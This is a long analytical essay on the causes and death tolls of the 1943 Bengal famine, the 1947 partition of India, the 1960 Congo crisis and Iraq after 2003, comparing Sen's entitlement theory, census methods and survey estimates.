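A labourer can therefore go hungry because there is less work, wages fall, or food prices rise. Sen calls any of these a trade entitlement failure. A peasant whose own crop dies suffers a direct entitlement failure, and may starve while the markets are full of food.

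The first kind can happen with almost no change in the harvest, as in this invented district. Each of its 1,000 labouring families needs 600 kilograms of rice a year and spends its whole income on rice. The other buyers are townspeople, the army and traders. Growers keep 1,500 tonnes for themselves and sell the rest, and the price settles at the level where the buyers' money pays for all the rice on sale. In the second year, the other buyers have nearly three times as much to spend because of the war, while the labourers' wages rise by 10%.

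| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 3,000 tonnes | 2,970 tonnes |
| Rice on sale | 1,500 tonnes | 1,470 tonnes |
| Income of each labouring family | 80 rupees | 88 rupees |
| Total spending by other buyers | 70,000 rupees | 206,000 rupees |
| Price per kilogram | 0.10 rupees | 0.20 rupees |
| Rice each labouring family can buy | 800 kg | 440 kg |
| Rice bought by others | 700 tonnes | 1,030 tonnes |

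The harvest fell by 1%, but the labourers could buy 45% less rice. They went hungry because other people's incomes rose and theirs did not. If the harvest had shrunk by the same amount and nobody's income had changed, each family could still have bought about 784 kilograms.

People can therefore starve even when there is enough food overall, if their labour no longer buys enough of it. *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (Sen, 1981) argues that famines often happen without any significant fall in food per head. Food may even leave a starving region if buyers elsewhere can pay more, as it left Ireland for England in the 1840s. All of this can happen without anyone breaking the law. In Bengal, people died in front of well-stocked shops that the state was protecting.

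The state can also enlarge a person's entitlement, through a pension, unemployment benefit or guaranteed work. Sen thinks this is why rich countries have no famines. A high average income doesn't feed workers who lose their jobs, and without benefits many of them would have almost nothing to exchange for food.

Sen acknowledges that the theory has limits. It leaves out food that armies or looters take by force, and it explains starvation better than the epidemics that cause many famine deaths. It is also so general that nearly any famine fits it, since a peasant whose crop fails has lost an entitlement too. Evidence of a food shortage therefore can't refute the theory, only Sen's more specific claim that Bengal had no remarkable shortage in 1943.

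### Was Bengal short of rice?

Sen added the harvests available for 1943 to net imports and found that supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. After he adjusted for wheat imports and population growth, food per head was about 9% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

But 1941 is a doubtful baseline for adequate food. Dyson found that conceptions had already begun to decline that year, and food prices were above normal, so people may have been in some difficulty. The comparison also leaves out rice stored from earlier harvests, because nobody had measured it. Sen saw no sign in two- and three-year averages of supply that stocks had run down, but these averages are a weak substitute for measuring the stocks directly.

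Peter Bowbrick rejects Sen's analysis entirely. He argues that it is systematically inconsistent with its sources and that the theory is more likely to cause famines than to cure them. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, makes a more measured case for a real shortage.

Rainfall in late 1942 was above average across much of western Bengal, though only six of 91 weather stations recorded extreme amounts. A cyclone had knocked down flowering rice plants, making them more vulnerable to a fungus, and farmers did not realise how bad the damage was until they had harvested. One plant pathologist later wrote that no other plant epidemic in the scientific literature was as devastating. Others doubt that it was so severe, but official forecasts imply that the winter crop fell by more than half in six districts.

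Ó Gráda also argues that if speculators had been hoarding huge stocks, the government's searches should have found them. In June 1943 the government sent some 30,000 temporary workers to help search the countryside, and in August nearly 3,000 officers searched Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. They found a little over 300,000 tons in the districts, which the provincial government said was not surplus, and almost no illegal hoards in Calcutta. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice. After the good harvest at the end of 1943, prices also fell less than they should have if traders had been releasing hidden stocks.

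This is strong evidence against a few large hoards, but weaker evidence against millions of households and small farmers each keeping back a little more than usual. That would also have raised the price, and inspectors would have classed what they kept as ordinary stocks.

Estimates of the shortage vary widely. The Famine Inquiry Commission put it at three weeks' supply, or about 6% of a year's needs. A leading rice merchant estimated it at one million tons, about 11%. The provincial agriculture minister's figures for February 1943 imply about 26%. Ó Gráda doubts that anyone can now settle the amount, but notes that Bengal normally grew barely enough for subsistence.

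Ó Gráda thinks that Bengal could have coped with such a deficit in peacetime, and blames the war effort's demand for food and ships. In January 1943 the Viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told Bengal's chief minister to find more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". By July Linlithgow was asking London for food as a matter of extreme urgency. The War Cabinet offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, and in September it refused to divert ships to carry grain before the next Indian harvest. The commander of British forces in India had pleaded that food was at least as important as munitions.

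Sen's account holds up better as an explanation of who died than as a measure of the rice supply. Prices and wages, not a 10% shortage alone, determined that labourers would starve and sharecroppers would mostly live. In Ó Gráda's own figures, the size of the crop loss also did not predict where people died. Harvests fell most in the west, but nearly two thirds of the excess deaths were in the east, which normally had to bring in rice and could no longer get it at a price people could pay.

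Bowbrick's warning also has some merit. British and Indian officials spent months insisting that Bengal had enough rice and that hoarders were to blame, and this belief made it easier for London to refuse imports. Sen, however, did not conclude that imports were unnecessary, and argued that relief needs a large public stock of food whatever has caused the famine.

### Democracy and a free press

Sen later claimed that famines do not happen in working democracies with a free press. The proposed explanation is that leaders and the public learn from newspapers and public meetings that people are starving, and leaders who expect to face voters then have a reason to act.

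Some evidence supports this. Besley and Burgess, cited by Ó Gráda, found that state governments in India after independence gave more generous disaster relief where newspaper circulation and electoral accountability were greater. The record of Bengal's press is also consistent with it. Wartime censors suppressed the details of the 1942 cyclone until January 1943, and for months the Statesman, Calcutta's most influential English-language newspaper, repeated the official line on hoarders. It changed course in July and published photographs of the starving in August, the same month the government accepted responsibility for feeding destitute people in the city.

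Bengal also had an elected ministry and an opposition that openly demanded a declaration of famine, but neither could order ships to bring in food. The War Cabinet had that power, and it answered to British voters, not Bengalis. Democracy protects people from famine only if those who are starving, or others who care about them, can vote out the government that controls the food.

Critics' counterexamples include the Bihar famine of 1966–67, when India was a democracy, and the Bangladesh famine of 1974, a year after an election there. Others point to hunger deaths under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. How much these cases matter depends on how many deaths make a famine and on what counts as a working democracy. The claim cannot be tested if every famine is taken as proof that the democracy was not working.

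Elections cannot explain the whole decline of famine in India, though the country has had no famine on Bengal's scale since independence. Maharatna found that famines had become rarer and less severe since the 1870s, as relief became more generous and transport improved. Before 1943, India had gone more than thirty years under colonial rule without a major famine. War may matter as much as the form of government. Ó Gráda concludes in *Making Famine History* that war and totalitarianism caused more famine deaths in the twentieth century than overpopulation and economic backwardness did.

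### Who was fed, and when

The government protected Calcutta first because the city's factories supplied the war effort. From August 1942, employers sold food to their workers at controlled prices with official help. By the end of the year, schemes run by chambers of commerce covered about 790,000 employees, and public bodies supplied food to another 300,000. Most people who died in the city's streets had walked there from the countryside. At the end of October 1943, the government passed an ordinance to remove these rural migrants to camps outside the city.

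Rural relief was small and late. Officials opened a few relief works near Dacca in March 1943, but Maharatna finds that direct food relief did not reach a significant scale until September, when the death rate had already risen alarmingly. According to *The Bengal Famine*, the government put its main effort into trying to "break the Calcutta market" by selling grain there, hoping to frighten hoarders into selling theirs.

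India had a better method on paper in the Famine Code of 1883, under which declaring a famine obliged officials to provide paid work and food relief. Paid work restores people's purchasing power. In the invented district, another 54 rupees per family would let the labourers buy their 600 kilograms again, and the other buyers would still have more rice than in the first year. Where rice really is short, extra money raises the price for everyone who does not receive it, so the government needs grain as well.

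The provincial government never declared a famine. The governor, Sir Thomas Rutherford, told the Viceroy that the government did not have enough food to provide the rations the Famine Code required. Bengal's imports of rice and wheat averaged about 109,000 tons a quarter until September 1943. They rose to 276,000 tons in the last three months of the year, when the worst of the starvation was over and the epidemics were at their height.

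## The end of empire in India and the Congo: violence when authority changes hands

Four years after the Bengal famine, Britain left India and divided it into India and Pakistan. Hundreds of thousands of people died in the violence and flight of 1947, most of them in Punjab, a north-western province where there was no famine or war. In 1960 the Belgian Congo began to break up within two weeks of independence. Both colonial powers left people fighting over who would govern them, and that may have contributed more to the deaths than the haste of their departure, which is a common explanation.

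### Ten weeks to divide a country

On 20 February 1947 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, announced that Britain would leave India by June 1948. He did not settle who would take over. The Congress party wanted a single country, while the Muslim League, led by Muhammad Ali Jinnah, wanted a separate state for Muslims. A new viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, arrived in March and soon decided that a single government was impossible. The parties publicly accepted partition on 3 June, and the next day Mountbatten announced that the handover would take place on 15 August, ten months early.

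Punjab in the west and Bengal in the east both had mixed populations, so the new border had to run through them. Sir Cyril Radcliffe, a British lawyer who had never been to India, arrived on 8 July and drew it from an office in Delhi. The government published the border on 17 August, after both countries had become independent, so people in the disputed districts had celebrated or dreaded independence without knowing which country they were in.

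The institutions that might have kept order were splitting up during the same weeks. A committee was dividing Punjab's finances, police and senior civil service, down to the office equipment, and the army was about to split in two. A Boundary Force of mixed units patrolled the Punjab border districts, but the number of refugees overwhelmed it, and its soldiers' loyalties to their own communities made it hard to command. The authorities disbanded it by the end of August.

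*The 1947 Partition of British India* (Leaning and Bhadada, 2022) describes how officials long failed to notice what was coming. Provincial governors reported to the viceroy every fortnight, but they filed killings between communities under crime or political agitation because they were looking for threats to British rule. On 25 June the cabinet in Delhi heard that the city already had 70,000 refugees, and ministers proposed a special officer to deal with them. Nobody took up the task until 6 September. By then about 100,000 people a day were crossing the border in Punjab, according to the governor of the Pakistani side.

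Britain had little force of its own in India. About 90,000 British nationals lived among some 319 million people in the provinces Britain ruled directly, and the state relied on Indian police and soldiers. When the army's commander asked for three more British brigades in early 1946, the British government refused because the war had left its forces too depleted.

### Why neighbours struck first

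The killing began a year before the handover, when a Muslim League day of protest on 16 August 1946 turned into several days of slaughter in Calcutta. The violence then spread to other parts of Bengal and to Bihar. In March 1947, after Punjab's coalition government resigned, organised Muslim groups attacked Hindus and Sikhs around Rawalpindi for at least ten days, and some 40,000 people fled. Anti-Muslim riots followed in Lahore and Amritsar.

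Fear can lead to such attacks even when both communities would prefer peace. Suppose two communities share a village and each must decide whether to wait or attack. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | Neighbours wait | Neighbours attack |
|---|---|---|
| This community waits | 10 | 0 |
| This community attacks | 6 | 3 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. The worst is to wait and be attacked. If *p* is the probability that the neighbours will attack, the two choices are worth:

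waiting = 10 × (1 − *p*)

attacking = 6 × (1 − *p*) + 3 × *p*

Attacking is the better choice once *p* exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. The neighbours face the same choice, so anything one side does to protect itself, such as buying guns or posting guards, makes the other side think an attack is more likely. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

Reliable police can prevent it. If troops would rescue a community under attack, raising the value of waiting and being attacked from 0 to 4, waiting would be the better choice however frightened people were. In Punjab that protection was disappearing. The police were outnumbered, and people increasingly expected policemen to side with their own community. The three main religious groups also had their own militias, which the British called private armies.

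The undecided border gave people another reason to attack. Many thought they could influence where it went by changing who lived in a district, according to VoxDev's *Drawing the line* (2017). In the example, if land or political control raised the value of striking first from 6 to 8, attacking would become the better choice at a probability of only 40%.

*Violence, Migration and the Making of the Refugee* notes that historians still disagree about how much of the violence was planned. Leaning and Bhadada describe a pattern of an attack in one place, revenge nearby and then a lull, which looks like fear and anger spreading from village to village. But attacks on trains and refugee columns had to be organised, and Punjab had many people who could do that.

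### What the soldiers had learned

India had mobilised about 2.9 million troops in the Second World War, a large share of them from Punjab. Jha and Wilkinson (2012), in *Does Combat Experience Foster Organizational Skill?*, asked whether veterans with more combat experience made ethnic cleansing more effective. They compared how many members of religious minorities had disappeared from each district through flight, conversion or death.

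The army recruited from particular places and groups, which may have been more prone to violence anyway, so simply comparing districts with many and few veterans would be misleading. The researchers instead used the wartime postings of infantry battalions, which the army treated as interchangeable and sent wherever the enemy attacked, regardless of where the men came from. When Japan entered the war, for example, some battalions saw heavy fighting while similar ones did not. As a result, otherwise similar districts had different amounts of combat experience, effectively by chance.

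For each additional month of combat experience among a district's soldiers, about 17,000 more members of the minority disappeared from the district, either by leaving or by dying. This effect is large, but even several more months of combat would account for only part of the nearly 900,000 people that Amritsar district lost. In mixed districts whose veterans had seen more combat, more of the minority left but fewer people died in the process, which suggests that the veterans had learned to threaten and organise as well as kill.

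Ethnic cleansing was less severe in districts where the minority itself had combat experience. This fits better with attackers choosing people who could not defend themselves than with fear alone, because a well-organised minority should frighten its neighbours most. Cleansing was also less severe where the two groups depended on each other economically. In old port towns with a long history of trade between Muslims and Hindus, combat experience was associated with less cleansing, according to VoxDev.

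Organisation also saved lives. Lyallpur, a Muslim-majority district, had a large Sikh minority whose veterans had averaged four months of front-line combat. There was little of the violence that occurred in neighbouring districts. When the border left Lyallpur well inside Pakistan, a local Sikh leader decided to evacuate his people. They marched about 20 miles a day in columns of 40,000 to 60,000, with armed horsemen on the flanks, bugle signals and night guards. The study cannot show how many would have died without this discipline, but its statistical results and the Lyallpur evacuation both suggest that organisation reduced the death toll.

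### How many moved, and how many died

VoxDev cites estimates of 180,000 to one million people killed between March 1947 and January 1948. These estimates rest largely on reports by officials, who could not see much of what happened in the countryside. Estimates based on censuses include unreported deaths, but they also count some people who did not die.

Bharadwaj, Khwaja and Mian (2008), in *The Big March*, matched districts in the 1931 census with those in the 1951 censuses of India and Pakistan. In the later censuses, 14.5 million people reported having moved because of partition. The censuses did not record departures, so the researchers estimated how many Muslims each Indian district, and how many Hindus and Sikhs each Pakistani district, would have had in 1951 without partition. In their example, a district had 100,000 Muslims in 1931 and should have had 200,000 by 1951, but the census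 found only 50,000, so 150,000 had gone.

This method gives 17.9 million departures across the subcontinent. Since 14.5 million people arrived, 3.4 million were missing. About 2.2 million of them disappeared along the Punjab border, and the proportion missing was almost the same among Muslim migrants (16.1%) as among Hindu and Sikh migrants (15.6%).

The estimate of the number missing is sensitive to error because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If 10% fewer people had left than the researchers estimated, the number missing would fall from 3.4 million to 1.6 million. The estimate of departures depends on an assumed growth rate for each minority. The researchers calculated this rate by taking the majority's growth from 1931 to 1951 and adjusting it by the ratio of the two groups' growth rates between 1901 and 1921. That earlier period included the 1918 influenza pandemic,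 which killed millions of Indians, so the ratio may not hold in ordinary times.

The missing also include people who did not die. Some converted, including women abducted by men of the other religion. Others moved to a third country or did not tell census takers that they were refugees. The projection also includes children the refugees would have had by 1951, so babies who were never born count as missing. Deaths from cholera and exhaustion on the road belong in a toll of partition, but they are indirect deaths that reports of killings would leave out.

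The 1943 famine makes the problem worse in Bengal. Hill, Seltzer and colleagues (2005), in *The partition of India*, found that the province's population grew much more slowly in the 1940s than in the 1930s, and thought the famine was probably the reason. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that this approach gave about nine million missing people in Bengal, far too many to blame on partition. Their own figure for the Bengal border is 1.34 million, but it assumes that the famine killed Muslims and Hindus at the same rate. Labourers died at much higher rates than peasants, so the assumption fails if labourers made up a larger share of one religious group than of the other.

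In its main study of Punjab, published in 2008, Hill's team followed age groups from one census to the next. People who were 20 to 29 in 1941 should appear as 30 to 39 in 1951, minus the normal number of deaths in between. The team counted both halves of Punjab together so that people who had only crossed the new border would not be counted as missing. It also allowed for other migration and for men who had died in the war. Between two and three million people remained unaccounted for.

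This broadly agrees with the other estimate for the Punjab border, which used a different method. But the age-group method relies on the 1941 census, which Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided because they did not trust it. The census commissioner had complained that some communities treated the census-takers as "ready tools of faction". If communities exaggerated their numbers in 1941 to strengthen their political claims, the people they invented would be counted as missing in 1951. The officials' reports are probably too low, and two to three million is closer to an upper limit for Punjab than to the actual death toll.

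Migration estimates need the same care. Leaning and Bhadada write in their introduction that 15 to 18 million people crossed the Punjab border alone, citing Bharadwaj and colleagues. But that range matches the cited study's figures for the whole subcontinent. Bharadwaj and colleagues found about 10.7 million arrivals in the west and 3.2 million in the east.

### The Congo in July 1960

Belgium gave the Congo even less preparation for self-government than Britain had given India. The Congolese first voted in 1957, in local elections. After riots in the capital in January 1959, Belgium promised independence, and at a conference in Brussels early in 1960 it agreed to leave on 30 June. The country then had at most a few dozen Congolese university graduates, and Belgians held nearly all of the several thousand senior posts in the administration. The army had about 25,000 Congolese soldiers and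 some 1,000 Belgian officers, but no Congolese officers.

Congolese soldiers mutinied on 5 July, five days after independence. They wanted promotion and better pay, and their Belgian commander had told them that independence would change nothing in the army. Some soldiers attacked their officers and European civilians. Most Belgian officials fled within weeks, leaving courts, hospitals and tax offices without trained staff. Belgium sent in troops without the new government's consent, and on 11 July the mining province of Katanga declared independence with Belgian support. The secession deprived the central government of much of its revenue. Part of the diamond-producing province of Kasai seceded in August.

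The central government then broke apart. In September the president and the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, dismissed each other, and the army chief, Joseph Mobutu, seized power. Lumumba's opponents killed him in Katanga in January 1961. By then rival governments backed by different foreign powers controlled different parts of the country. A United Nations force of up to about 20,000 troops ended Katanga's secession in January 1963, but a large rebellion broke out in the east the next year.

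Writers often put the death toll of the crisis of 1960 to 1965 at 100,000, but nobody has established that figure by a method others could check. The colonial government carried out a sample survey in the 1950s, but the country held no full census until 1984, so demographers cannot compare age groups before and after the crisis as they did in Punjab. Deaths of foreigners are fairly well documented. The United Nations lost about 250 people over four years, and far fewer Europeans died in the mutiny than people feared at the time.

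The number of Congolese deaths is much less certain. In August 1960 government soldiers massacred Luba civilians in the part of Kasai that had seceded, and accounts of the number killed range from hundreds to thousands. Hunger then spread among the Luba refugees who had crowded into the region. Relief workers reported about 200 deaths a day at the peak of the famine, which food aid brought under control in early 1961. There are no comparable figures for people who died because their clinic had lost its doctor, so any total for the crisis leaves out an unknown number of indirect deaths.

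The flight of Belgian officials and the mutiny made the crisis possible, but neither had to lead to years of fighting. Soldiers in Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, mutinied in January 1964 over the same grievances of low pay and foreign officers. The president, Julius Nyerere, asked Britain for help, and British marines disarmed the mutineers within days. Few people died. Nyerere could ask for help because hardly anyone in the country disputed his presidency. In the Congo, Belgian troops arrived uninvited, and the province of Katanga seceded the next day.

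### The colonies that nobody remembers as a crisis

The transitions to independence in India and the Congo are famous partly because they went so badly. More than 80 colonies have become independent since 1945, most of them without a war. A fairer sample would include every colony that became independent in a given region and period, whatever the outcome.

Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960, but only the Congo and Cameroon had large-scale violence that year or the next. In Cameroon, a rebellion against French rule had begun in 1955 and continued against the government that France left in power. The other 15 countries included Nigeria, Senegal, Niger and Madagascar. Several of the 15 had few graduates and armies that still relied on foreign officers.

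This count measures only the risk at the handover, so it leaves out later wars such as Nigeria's civil war of 1967 to 1970, which killed perhaps a million people or more, mainly through hunger, and Chad's, which began in 1965. Counting only a short period makes decolonisation look safer than it was, but the longer the period, the harder it is to attribute deaths to the handover itself. Researchers have used larger samples to study whether changes of government raise the risk of civil war in general.

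The peaceful handovers had several advantages, but few had all of them. Ghana, which Britain ruled as the Gold Coast, was unusually well prepared. Kwame Nkrumah led an elected government for six years under British supervision before independence in 1957, so the handover changed little about who ran the country from day to day. Preparation was not enough in India. It had Indian ministers in its provinces from 1937 and many experienced Indian officials, but they disagreed about whether India should remain one country.

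Colonial powers that refused to leave could also cause many deaths. France fought for nearly eight years to keep Algeria, where it had about a million European settlers, and hundreds of thousands of people died before independence in 1962. Portugal fought in three African colonies from the early 1960s until 1974. In these places the deadliest period came before the handover, and a quicker departure could have saved lives.

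### Was it the haste?

France left Guinea faster than Britain left India or Belgium left the Congo. In a referendum on 28 September 1958, Guineans voted against joining a new French community of states, and the country became independent four days later. The French government cut off aid and withdrew most of its officials, who took files and equipment with them. No civil war followed. Ahmed Sékou Touré's party already controlled the local government and had won nearly all the seats in the assembly, so it was clear who would govern. Touré later became a brutal dictator, and many people died in his prisons, but those deaths had little to do with how quickly France left.

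Mozambique and Angola, two of Portugal's last African colonies, make a closer comparison. After a coup in Lisbon in April 1974, the new government decided to leave both, and they became independent in 1975. Most Portuguese settlers left each country within a couple of years, taking their skills with them. In Mozambique, Portugal agreed to hand power to Frelimo, the only liberation movement of any strength. Settlers who opposed the deal rebelled briefly in September 1974, and people died in the riots, but the country reached independence without a civil war. Angola had three rival armed movements with foreign backers. Portugal persuaded them to share power in January 1975, but the agreement failed within months, and they were fighting for the capital on independence day.

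Mozambique's own civil war began about two years later, supported by the white government of neighbouring Rhodesia, and eventually killed hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison still suggests that a rushed handover is much more dangerous when armed groups disagree about who should receive power.

In India, Punjab and Bengal can be compared within a single handover, because they had the same deadline, the same delay in publishing the border and the same lawyer drawing it. Bharadwaj and colleagues' figures show that the two provinces nevertheless changed differently.

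| Area | Share of population that left | Religious minority in 1931 | Religious minority in 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Punjab | 29.8% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Pakistani Punjab | 20.9% | 22% | 0.16% |
| West Bengal (India) | 6.3% | 30% | 19% |
| East Bengal (now Bangladesh) | 6.5% | 30% | 22% |

Bengal also had much less killing around the handover, though it had seen some of the worst riots a year earlier. It was divided in the same haste and its border was also undecided, so those two factors alone cannot explain what happened in Punjab. The provinces differed in other important ways. Punjab had many more combat veterans, and its Sikhs faced a border that would cut through the middle of their community. The Rawalpindi massacres had taken place in Punjab only five months before, while in Bengal, Gandhi had worked to calm the violence. People in Bengal still moved, but over a longer period.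 Tufts University's *India* reports that the Muslim share of East Bengal's population rose from 71% in 1941 to 75% in 1951 and 80% in 1961.

The timing of the violence in India is also evidence against haste as the original cause. The Calcutta killings came before Britain had set a date for leaving, and the Rawalpindi massacres came when the deadline was still more than a year away. Punjab's governor, Sir Evan Jenkins, blamed the February announcement for setting off the disorder in his province. Britain had said that its rule would end, but not who would replace it. Bringing the date forward in June did not create the contest for power, though it left people less time to settle it peacefully.

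Britain might not have been able to use more time well. In early February 1947 the outgoing viceroy, Lord Wavell, warned London that "our power to influence events is rapidly diminishing". If the police and army were going to divide along religious lines anyway, another ten months of British rule could have meant more killing under a government that could not stop it. Punjab's partition in 1947 happened only once, so nobody can test whether a later handover would have led to fewer deaths.

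Haste is easier to blame for the deaths that came after people began to flee. Trains had to stop often for water, and armed gangs waited at the stops. Slow columns of families blocked the roads and were easy to attack. More escorts, camps and guarded watering points would have saved lives whatever had started the violence, but they take time to arrange. The governments did little to prepare them because officials did not expect many people to move. On 4 June, the day he gave the new date, Mountbatten told reporters he did not expect a large transfer of population.

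## Iraq after 2003 and the statistics of regime change and civil war

In Iraq, foreign powers removed the government and then dissolved much of the state. American, British and other forces invaded in March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. Within three years, Sunni and Shia Arab armed groups were fighting a civil war. As in India and the Congo at the end of colonial rule, nobody had settled who would rule. Survey estimates of violent Iraqi deaths in those three years differ by a factor of four. Political scientists have looked for patterns across more than a hundred countries, because a single case is not enough to tell how often a change of regime leads to war.

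### Two orders in May 2003

The Coalition Provisional Authority, an American-led administration under the diplomat Paul Bremer, governed Iraq from May 2003 to June 2004. Its first order, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003), took effect on 16 May. The Baath party had ruled since 1968, and many Iraqis had joined it to get or keep a job. The order dismissed everyone who held one of the party's four senior ranks and banned them from public employment. It also required officials to interview the top three layers of managers in every ministry, state company, university and hospital, and to dismiss any full party members, even those of low rank. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from about 20,000 to 100,000.

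A week later, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003) abolished the army, navy, air force, Republican Guard and intelligence services, along with the ministries of defence and information and the National Olympic Committee. The army had about 385,000 members. Some accounts put the number dismissed above 700,000, but they include the Interior Ministry and its police, which the order did not list.

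Most of those dismissed were to receive a final payment, though the authority had not yet decided how much. Senior party members would get no payment or pension. The order presumed that every officer ranked colonel or above was a senior party member unless he could prove otherwise, so it cut off the income of the people who knew best how to organise an armed force.

The authority soon retreated on some of this. After former soldiers protested in Baghdad, it promised in June to pay most of them monthly. According to its list of orders, it created an Iraqi Civil Defense Corps on 3 September and amended the dissolution order ten days later. In December, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *De-Ba'athification* (2003) gave control of the purge to the Iraqi Governing Council, made up of Iraqi politicians Bremer had appointed. The council's commission, under the former exile Ahmed Chalabi, applied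 the rules more strictly than many American officials wanted.

### From the dismissals to civil war

The United States had about 150,000 troops in a country of some 25 million people, too few to police it. Looters had stripped the ministries in April, and large stores of ammunition lay unguarded. Some of the dismissed officers joined insurgent groups, bringing their training and their knowledge of where the weapons were.

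Many Sunni Arabs also saw the orders as directed at their whole community, because they made up about a fifth of the population but had held most of the senior posts in the army and the party. In August 2003 jihadists set off a truck bomb at the United Nations headquarters in Baghdad, killing 22 people, including the head of the mission. Ten days later, they killed a leading Shia cleric and scores of worshippers with a bomb in Najaf. They hoped in part to provoke a war between Sunnis and Shias.

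Most Sunni Arabs boycotted the January 2005 election. Shia parties won and took over the Interior Ministry, and members of their militias joined the police. Sunnis in mixed districts now had reason to fear the police as well as their neighbours, which left them in a security dilemma like the one in Punjab in 1947. After bombers destroyed a major Shia shrine in Samarra in February 2006, militias and insurgents began killing people on a large scale because of their sect. By late 2006, around 3,000 civilians were dying violently each month.

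Violence fell sharply from the second half of 2007. The United States had sent reinforcements and was paying about 100,000 men, mostly Sunnis and many of them former insurgents, to guard their own districts. This suggests that pay and a recognised role mattered to the men who had lost both in 2003. But by then militias had also driven either Sunnis or Shias out of much of Baghdad, which left fewer people to attack.

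Bremer and his adviser Walter Slocombe later argued that there had been no army left to dissolve. The conscripts, most of them Shia, had gone home during the invasion, and looters had wrecked the barracks. Recalling the army would have put Shia recruits back under Sunni officers, and the Kurds might have seceded. There are other reasons to think war would have come anyway. Any elected government would have ended Sunni Arabs' hold on the state. The Shia exile parties had brought their own militias, and foreign jihadists were arriving. American soldiers had already shot dead more than a dozen people at a protest in Fallujah in April.

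These points explain why some fighting was likely, but not why it became so severe. American officers in Baghdad had been collecting the names of Iraqi soldiers willing to return to work, and the authority could have paid Iraqi officers even if it dissolved the army. After 1945, the Allies dissolved Germany's armed forces and purged Nazi officials without provoking an insurgency, but they had millions of soldiers in the country and were holding most of the German army prisoner. In Iraq, an insurgency was already starting, and the orders probably made it larger and more skilful. They were especially dangerous because the occupiers had so few troops.

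### How many Iraqis died

Researchers have counted Iraqi deaths from news reports and estimated them from household surveys.

| Estimate | Period from March 2003 | Deaths included | Deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | To June 2006 | Reported violent deaths of civilians | 48,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | To June 2006 | Violent deaths | 151,000 (104,000 to 223,000) |
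| Burnham and colleagues | To July 2006 | Violent deaths | 601,000 (426,000 to 794,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues | To July 2006 | Excess deaths from all causes | 655,000 (393,000 to 943,000) |
| Hagopian and colleagues | To June 2011 | Excess deaths from all causes | 405,000 (48,000 to 751,000) |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Iraq Body Count, a group of volunteers and researchers, lists civilian deaths reported in the media and adds figures from morgues, hospitals and officials. It leaves out combatants and unreported deaths, so its total is a minimum. Hagopian and colleagues (2013) counted deaths from illness as well as violence, and covered five more years than the Iraq Family Health Survey and Burnham and colleagues (2006). But those two surveys both estimated violent deaths in almost the same period, and their uncertainty intervals do not overlap.

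Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization carried out the Iraq Family Health Survey in 2006 and 2007. Interviewers questioned 9,345 households but could not safely reach about a tenth of the chosen areas, most of them in Baghdad and the western province of Anbar. The researchers filled these gaps using the geographical pattern of deaths in Iraq Body Count's data. They then adjusted for deaths that families had not reported, which by itself raised the violent death rate by about half. Some families may also have hidden violent deaths from government interviewers.

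Burnham and colleagues questioned 1,849 households in 47 areas. They recorded 300 violent deaths after the invasion, so each one represented about 2,000 nationwide. With only 47 areas, a few unusual ones could change the result a lot. When families were asked for a death certificate, they produced one 92% of the time, which supports the reported deaths.

Neil Johnson, Michael Spagat and colleagues argued that the survey favoured homes near busy roads, where car bombs and patrols were more common. The teams had chosen a main street at random, then a residential street that crossed it, and started from a house there. Iraq Body Count pointed out that the estimate implied about a thousand violent deaths a day in the first half of 2006, of which the media and officials had noticed fewer than a tenth. The estimate also implied that officials had issued about half a million death certificates that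 did not appear in central records.

In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to disclose basic facts about the survey's method. Johns Hopkins University, Burnham's employer, found that interviewers had recorded names in violation of the approved plan, but found no evidence of invented data. The possible bias towards main streets might explain part of the fourfold gap with the other survey, but probably not all of it.

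American military records, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, provide another check. They list about 66,000 civilian deaths between 2004 and 2009, and Iraq Body Count estimated that about 15,000 of these were missing from its own list. If the media had missed nine deaths in ten, as the Burnham estimate implies, far more of the deaths in the military records should have been new. The check is imperfect because soldiers and journalists both tend to record large attacks, and other researchers who compared the two lists found less overlap. Still, it suggests that the Burnham estimate is much too high.

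Hagopian and colleagues, a group that included Burnham, surveyed about 2,000 households in 2011. They estimated 461,000 excess deaths, including about 56,000 added for families that had left the country. They attributed more than 60% of the excess deaths to violence, and most of the others to failures of health care, sanitation and other services. Respondents were recalling deaths from up to ten years earlier, and the interval is so wide that it nearly reaches zero. Even so, the central estimate for eight years is lower than Burnham's earlier figure for three, although the later survey covered the worst months of the war.

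Differences in the baseline death rate do not explain the gap between the surveys. Burnham and colleagues found a rate of 5.5 per thousand a year before the invasion, compared with about 3.2 in the Iraq Family Health Survey and 2.9 in the 2011 survey. A higher baseline should lower the estimate of excess deaths, yet Burnham and colleagues' estimate was the highest. The baseline matters more for indirect deaths. In the Iraq Family Health Survey, the overall death rate rose from about 3.2 to 6.0 per thousand a year. For 27 million people over three and a quarter years, that implies roughly 250,000 excess deaths from all causes. But families forget older deaths more often than recent ones, which would make the rise look too large.

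A defensible range for violent deaths up to June 2006 is 100,000 to 225,000. Iraq Body Count's figure of about 162,000 violent deaths up to the American withdrawal in 2011, which includes combatants, is a reasonable minimum for that longer period, and 300,000 is a cautious upper limit. Total excess deaths up to the withdrawal were probably between 200,000 and 500,000, but the evidence for indirect deaths is weak. These ranges exclude the later war against the Islamic State, whose commanders included former officers of Saddam Hussein's army.

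### Are half-democratic countries the most dangerous?

Iraq's government in 2005 mixed real elections with militia rule and weak courts. Political scientists call such a government an intermediate regime, or anocracy, and many think it is the kind most likely to face a civil war. The best-known evidence comes from *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (Hegre, Gates and colleagues, 2001), a study of 152 countries from 1816 to 1992.

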